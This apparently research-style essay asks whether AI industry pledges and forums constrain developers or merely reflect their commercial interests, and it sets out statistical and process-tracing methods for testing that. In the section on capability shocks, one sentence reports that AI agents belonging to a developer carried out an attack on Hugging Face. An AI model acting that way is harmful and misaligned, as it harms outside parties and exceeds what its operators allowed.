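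Four non-profits have sued the same companies and Meta in a California state court to stop them from developing any new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

### The double bind

Felstead points out that the measures a developer needs to make its rivals trust a pause also help a plaintiff. He lists commitments, duties to notify the others, verification, and consequences for breaking the deal. Measures like these help rivals keep pacing in the formal models, but they would also show a court that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

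Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. If OpenAI accepted that condition in a signed document and a delay followed at both companies, this would be excellent evidence that a channel had constrained them. The document would also be nearly ideal evidence of an agreement for the subscribers' lawyers.

We should therefore expect good public evidence of constraint to be rare even if constraint is common, so the public record will tend to make the reflection view look stronger than it is. The lack of evidence doesn't support the constraint view either, since we would also expect it if the companies had never agreed to anything.

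The developers could avoid this problem by getting the government to require a pause, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. They may also lobby for that law together, since the Supreme Court has long protected joint requests to the government. But that protection didn't cover the Washington lawyers' boycott. They wanted the city to pass a law raising their fees, and they lost because they had jointly withheld their services to get it. By the same reasoning, Anthropic and OpenAI could jointly ask Congress for a 90-day waiting period, but they would take a serious legal risk if they agreed to observe it before Congress required it.

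## How to test whether a channel constrains or reflects

Nobody can rerun 2026 without the essays, the Frontier Model Forum or the White House Accord, so a researcher has to look for situations in which the constraint view and the reflection view predict different conduct. There are at least five kinds of such situations, and each can mislead in a different way.

### When keeping a promise becomes expensive

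The most direct test is to wait until keeping a promise hurts a company's business, as when Birch loses customers to a company that hasn't joined its six-week testing pledge. If Birch still tests thoroughly for the full six weeks, that would favour the view that the channel constrains conduct rather than reflects it, while shorter or more superficial testing would favour the opposite view.

A researcher could test the Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models this way, but would also need to know what the developer stood to earn by releasing the model. The signatories' record on an easier promise, to publish a safety framework, is not encouraging. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not published one, though doing so costs a large company very little.

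Researchers can also compare how well the same companies keep easy and demanding promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House first obtained in 2023, using 30 yes-or-no questions answered from what each company had published by the end of 2024. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme to catch threats from its own staff.

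This pattern fits the reflection view, since companies did the most where the market rewarded them. However, a company may have good reasons not to disclose its security measures, so a low score can result from secrecy rather than a broken promise.

The main danger with this test is that outsiders have to guess what a company gives up by complying. A delay that looks like a sacrifice may be convenient for a company that is short of computing power. A delay may also be involuntary, as when export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026. The order barred only foreign nationals, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), but Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality. Counting the suspension as restraint produced by a channel would still be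 a mistake.

### When the balance of capability changes

If a channel only reflects the developers' relative strength, their conduct should change when that strength does. Keohane and Martin thought the ideal experiment was impossible because institutions rarely change while everything else stays the same. They suggested looking for cases where conditions changed quickly while the institution stayed much the same, or where similar changes affected regions with different institutions.

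For example, Birch might fall from second place to fifth in a year while the text of its testing pledge stays the same. On the reflection view, Birch should start behaving like a company in fifth place, probably by cutting its testing to catch up. If it keeps testing as before, that favours the constraint view. Keohane and Martin cite a similar finding by John Duffield, who concluded that NATO's stable rules had kept the levels of its members' conventional forces steady, which theories based on power couldn't explain.

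The second version of the test compares how companies inside and outside a channel respond to the same shock. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face alarmed the whole industry, including xAI, which was not in the Frontier Model Forum, and most of its main American rivals, which were. A researcher could check whether the members responded more cautiously than xAI did. The result would be hard to interpret, because the agents that carried out the attack belonged to OpenAI, a Forum member.

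The reverse case, in which the channel changes and capabilities don't, would also be useful. Companies normally change their arrangements because something else has changed, so the best candidates are interruptions from outside. If a court stopped the safety talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tomorrow, the companies' capabilities would be the same the next day. Unchanged conduct over the following months would favour the reflection view, unless the talks had already had a lasting effect on that conduct.

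A rule's design can also change while the balance of power stays the same. Keohane and Martin report Ronald Mitchell's finding that compliance with rules on oil pollution at sea depended on the kind of rule. Rules about which tanks a ship could use greatly reduced the oil that crews discharged on purpose. Developers could similarly replace a promise of "adequate testing" with a promise to test for six weeks from a recorded date. If they complied much better with the second promise, its wording would have had an effect that their relative strength couldn't explain.

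For all these comparisons, a researcher needs dated measures of each developer's capability, including that of its unreleased models. Delay is the most likely source of error, because contracts, staffing and training schedules take months to change, and in the meantime a reflective channel can look like a constraining one. Before looking at the results, the researcher should decide how long to wait for these changes.

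### Members and comparable outsiders

Suppose some developers sign a testing pledge and others don't. A year later, the members' average testing time has risen from 6 weeks to 8, and in press releases they credit the pledge with the increase.

| | Before the pledge | After the pledge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | +2 |
| Outsiders | 5 weeks | 6.5 weeks | +1.5 |

The outsiders' testing time rose by 1.5 weeks without a pledge. If the members' time would have risen by the same amount without one, the pledge added only half a week. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. A larger increase among members than among outsiders favours the constraint view, and equal increases favour the reflection view.

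The half-week estimate could be too high or too low. If the members' testing time was already rising half a week a year faster than the outsiders' before anyone signed, the pledge may have added nothing. But the outsiders may have tested for longer because their customers expected them to match the pledge. If this accounts for one week of their increase, only half a week would have happened without the pledge, and the pledge added 1.5 weeks for members. So the same four averages are consistent with no effect and with an effect three times the first estimate. To choose between them, a researcher needs testing times from several years before the pledge and evidence about why the outsiders tested for longer.

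In Wang and colleagues' scores, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies about 40 percent. The lowest-scoring members, Amazon and Meta, each got 67 percent, while the highest-scoring outsider, IBM, got 53 percent.

These scores fill only the "after" column of the table, because nobody scored the companies before they joined. All six members were also among the first seven companies to make the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories already had practices that suited the commitments. Such selection could explain the entire gap of more than 30 points. The scoring is also slightly circular, the fault Copeland found in studies of shared norms. One of the 30 questions asks whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information about risks, and most of the companies that earned this point did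 so through the Frontier Model Forum. That question accounts for only about 3 points of the gap.

### How little a handful of companies can prove

A difference between members and outsiders can also arise by chance. Suppose that four of eight developers join a pledge and that each member's testing time then rises by more than any outsider's. There are 70 ways to choose four developers from eight, and only one picks the four with the largest increases. If the pledge had no effect and its members were chosen at random, the probability of this result would be 1/70, or about 1.4 percent.

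This is a permutation test, and the probability is its p-value. The test is one-sided because the researcher is looking only for longer testing among members. Researchers conventionally want a p-value below 5 percent. With eight developers, a result could just meet that threshold, but a less clear-cut one might easily miss it.

There are only six ways to choose five members from six developers, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, or about 17 percent. Even if all five members doubled their testing time and the outsider stopped testing, the result would not be statistically significant.

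The real situation is closer to this second case. Of the five main American frontier developers, only xAI is outside the Forum, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/5. Counting Microsoft and Amazon lowers it to 1/7. Adding five Chinese developers would lower it to 1/924, but they are much worse comparisons because they operate under a different government and different laws.

Standard statistical tests can produce too many false alarms when a channel has few members. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a treatment that had no effect, with 100 untreated units for comparison. A common test that should have raised a false alarm 5 percent of the time did so 15 percent of the time with five treated units and 84 percent with one. Adding more non-members to the comparison doesn't solve this, because the difficulty comes from the small number of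 members. Some methods instead use a long record of earlier periods, but they usually assume that the record is fairly stable, which few people would say of the last three years of AI development.

A very small p-value also doesn't show whether a channel constrains companies' conduct or reflects it. In Wang and colleagues' data, the six highest scores all belong to Forum members. There are 8,008 ways to choose six companies from 16, so choosing members at random would produce this result once in 8,008 tries on average. Chance is therefore a poor explanation of the gap, but companies didn't join the Forum at random, and members may have differed from the other companies before they joined.

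### Whether the message or the conduct came first

A cause has to come before its effect. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, calls this kind of requirement a hoop test, which can rule out an explanation but can't confirm one. OpenAI's first pauses came in the summer of 2026, so Amodei's essay in September can't have caused them. The essay could have caused Anthropic's delay in November, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did, since everything else that happened that month also came after the essay.

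If conduct changes soon after a message, and mainly at companies that had planned something else, that is evidence that the channel constrains conduct. If the change was already under way, that is evidence that the channel reflects it. The researcher needs to know when the decision was made and when the developers first discussed the matter, since either may have happened weeks before anything became public.

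A mistake about when coordination began or when conduct changed can reverse the result. If Alder and Birch talk privately in August, slow down in early September and endorse pacing later that month, an outsider will conclude that their conduct came first. If Alder decides in August to delay a model for technical reasons and announces a safety pledge before revealing the delay, the outsider will think the pledge caused the delay. A company might also change its conduct early to prepare for joining a channel, as countries may have done before they accepted the IMF's Article VIII.

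Developers could make this test much more reliable by giving their planned training and release dates to an evaluator before talks with rivals begin. The evaluator could later publish how many weeks each date had moved, but not the dates themselves. Each developer could do this separately, without showing rivals its plans.

### What managers wrote down

The most persuasive evidence for the constraint view would be a record of an argument in which somebody at Birch wants to release a model in week four, somebody else points to the pledge, and the company waits although it expects to lose money. If managers instead chose the later date for other reasons and mentioned the pledge only when drafting the press release, that would favour the reflection view. Lawyers looking for plus factors in an antitrust case want many of the same documents.

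People don't always write the truth, even to colleagues. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend treating a document as evidence that a particular person made a statement, and asking how likely that person would be to make it under each explanation. If Birch's head of safety writes that the pledge forbids an earlier release, the pledge may be the real reason for the delay, or the model may be late and the pledge a flattering excuse. An engineer's complaint that the model has been ready for two weeks and only the pledge is holding it up is stronger evidence, because the engineer gains nothing by making the pledge look important.

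The absence of such records is weak evidence, since fear of an antitrust suit discourages companies from creating them. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* notes that tracing a cause through documents and interviews can reveal how it worked but can't estimate its net effect. A record of a manager citing the pledge, for example, can't show whether the pledge delayed a model by a day or a month.

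### How much each observation should count

Some observations should change our minds much more than others. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another, measures how much. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

The probabilities in the table are invented. The last column assumes that we began by thinking both explanations equally likely.

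| Observation | Probability if the channel constrains | Probability if developers follow only their commercial interests | Likelihood ratio | Probability of constraint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members share warnings that help all of them | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| A member delays a valuable model although nothing forces it to | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 91% |

The sharing is almost no evidence either way, because we would expect it whether the channel constrains developers or only reflects what they would do anyway. A costly delay is unlikely in both cases, but it is ten times as likely if the channel constrains them. The constraint view doesn't require such delays to be common.

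CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a brief on costly signals in 2023 that helps explain the difference. A public promise hurts a company only if the company breaks it, so a company that already meant to keep it gives up nothing by making it. A delay is a sacrifice even for a company that keeps its word.

Many small pieces of evidence may not add up to strong evidence. If ten acts of sharing each had a likelihood ratio of 1.06 and were independent, they would raise the probability from 50 to 63 percent. But once a company has shared one jailbreak, we would expect it to share the next under either explanation, so later acts are weaker evidence. Fairfield and Charman therefore assess each piece of evidence given the earlier ones. Likewise, ten newspapers reporting Anthropic's six-week delay on Anthropic's word should count for little more than one.

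They also recommend measuring evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The costly delay in the table scores 10 decibels and the sharing about 0.2. They cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that people can't reliably judge differences smaller than about one decibel. They suggest 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, as the level for decisive evidence, so the delay is informative but far from decisive.

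The value of evidence also depends on which explanations we compare. Fairfield and Charman insist on naming the rival explanations. They discuss research on why no country has used nuclear weapons since the Second World War, which considered fear of retaliation, the weapons' lack of military usefulness, and a moral taboo. Testing the taboo against "anything else" would hide that the other two explanations lead to different predictions.

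A delayed AI model has at least three explanations. A channel may have constrained the developer, the delay may have suited it commercially, or it may have feared the model enough to wait whatever its rivals said. The third explanation fits the reflection view because the channel didn't change the developer's decision. Suppose we start by giving each explanation a probability of one third, and think a frightened developer would delay with a probability of 0.25. After we see the delay, the probabilities are 52 percent for the channel, 43 percent for fear and 5 percent for commercial convenience. The delay makes commercial convenience unlikely but does little to distinguish the channel's influence from fear.

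Fear alone is fairly likely to produce restraint, since it seems to have been enough when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, months before Amodei's essay. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, the company thought the model's hacking skills made a broad release irresponsible.

An evaluator could distinguish the channel's effect from that of fear with a record showing that the developer had set an earlier date, knew about the danger when it did so, and moved the date only after a rival had promised to wait. If the chance of finding such a record is 40 percent when the channel constrains and 5 percent under either alternative, finding one raises the probability that the channel constrains from 52 to 90 percent.

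### Telling thin effects from thick ones

Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, distinguishes three mechanisms by which institutions influence their members: strategic calculation, playing a role, and persuasion about what is right. If a channel constrains its members through calculation, the effect is thin and should disappear when monitoring ends. Roles and persuasion can produce a thick effect, which should persist after monitoring ends.

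The table shows testing times in weeks for three developers that look the same while an auditor is checking them.

| | Before the auditor arrives | While it checks | After it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Thin effect | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Thick effect | 4 | 6 | 6, perhaps falling slowly |

Without the first column, a researcher couldn't tell a thick effect from no effect, because in both cases nothing changes when the auditor leaves.

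*What makes a sanction "stick"?* (2012) tested a small version of this in the laboratory with 84 students in groups of four. In each round, every student received €4 and could put some of it into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. Some students could fine each other €1, some could only express disapproval, and some could do neither. After six rounds, the experimenters faked a computer crash and said that penalties no longer worked.

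| Average contribution | Rounds with penalties | Rounds after the crash | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | €3.18 | €1.45 | €0.79 |
| Disapproval | €2.55 | €1.90 | €1.56 |
| Neither | €0.87 | €0.50 | €0.54 |

Fines worked better than disapproval while they were in place, but their effect had nearly gone by the last round, when much of the effect of disapproval remained. Fines seem to have worked mostly by changing students' payoffs, and disapproval partly by changing what students thought they should do. The effect of the fines took a few rounds to wear off, so a researcher who checked too early might mistake the lingering effect of changed payoffs for a change in students' sense of what they should do.

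The result is less secure than the number of students suggests, because the analysis treats them as independent even though they influenced each other within seven groups per condition. An earlier experiment by David Masclet and colleagues found that contributions collapsed after players lost the power to express disapproval. The 2012 paper suggests that people may take the deliberate removal of a penalty, but not a crash, as permission to stop cooperating. For AI, an auditor unexpectedly running out of money would therefore be a better test than a government deciding that audits were unnecessary.

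Evidence from governments also gives some support for thin effects. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, argues that the prospect of joining the European Union or NATO was necessary for lasting compliance in the Central and Eastern European countries that had violated liberal norms. A country can receive that reward only once, so its conduct after joining tests whether it has internalized the norms. A developer that adopts release reviews to qualify for the Frontier Model Forum could be tested the same way a few years after admission.

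Thick effects create a further problem for the other tests. If years of meetings have convinced Birch's managers that eight weeks of testing is good for the company, a researcher looking for compliance against Birch's interests won't find any, and may conclude that the pledge only reflects what Birch wants. To avoid this mistake, the researcher has to know what the managers wanted before they joined the meetings.

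### The records that exist and those that don't

Researchers already have some of the material for these tests.

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Whether releases slowed after a message, and at which companies | The dates the developers had planned |
| System cards (developers' reports on a model's abilities and dangers) | Which dangers a developer tested for and what it found | Often when testing began, and whether a result changed a decision |
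| Safety frameworks | What a developer promised, and when it loosened the promise | Whether it kept the promise |
| Evaluator reports | Conditions inside a company, including its research speed | Comparable reports from its rivals |
| Court discovery | What managers wrote before a decision | Anything they avoided writing, and often anything the judge keeps confidential |

Court discovery depends on a lawsuit getting far enough, and the subscribers' case against four developers was still at an early stage in November 2026.

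Every test has to estimate what a developer would have done without the channel, so the most useful missing record is the original schedule. Researchers also lack the dates on which Forum members warned each other about dangerous capabilities, a public list of releases that managers proposed and then dropped, and a consistent measure of testing that includes staff and computing power as well as weeks.

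Conduct inside the companies is especially hard to see. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants developers to disclose certain severe risks to the government, warning that their internal use of their models may otherwise escape public scrutiny. Such a rule would help officials, but independent researchers would benefit only if the government published some of what it learned.

### Results that would count against each view

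Supporters of either view can explain away almost any result after seeing it. If a company makes a large sacrifice, supporters of the reflection view can say it must have wanted to. Supporters of the constraint view can say that a company that broke a pledge would have behaved even worse without one. To prevent this, both sides would have to write down in advance what each developer would do without the channel, how large an effect would matter, and how long they would wait for it.

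The reflection view would be hard to defend if a developer had a dated plan to release a model, learned of no new danger, and then kept testing because of a pledge while it lost customers. The evidence against it would be stronger if similar companies outside the pledge cut their testing under the same pressure, and if the developer went back to shorter testing when the pledge ended. One well-documented case would refute the claim that channels never change anything, but it would take several to show that they often do.

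The constraint view is harder to refute with a single case, because a channel can fail once and still help on other occasions. Its supporters should therefore specify a minimum effect in advance, such as an average of one extra week of testing whenever keeping the pledge would put a member at a commercial disadvantage. Their claim would fail if, over the next ten such occasions, members cut their testing as much as comparable outsiders did. It would also be weaker if reliable records repeatedly showed that developers decided to slow down before their first contact with a rival, or if managers who were free to write candidly never mentioned the pledge when they chose a release date.
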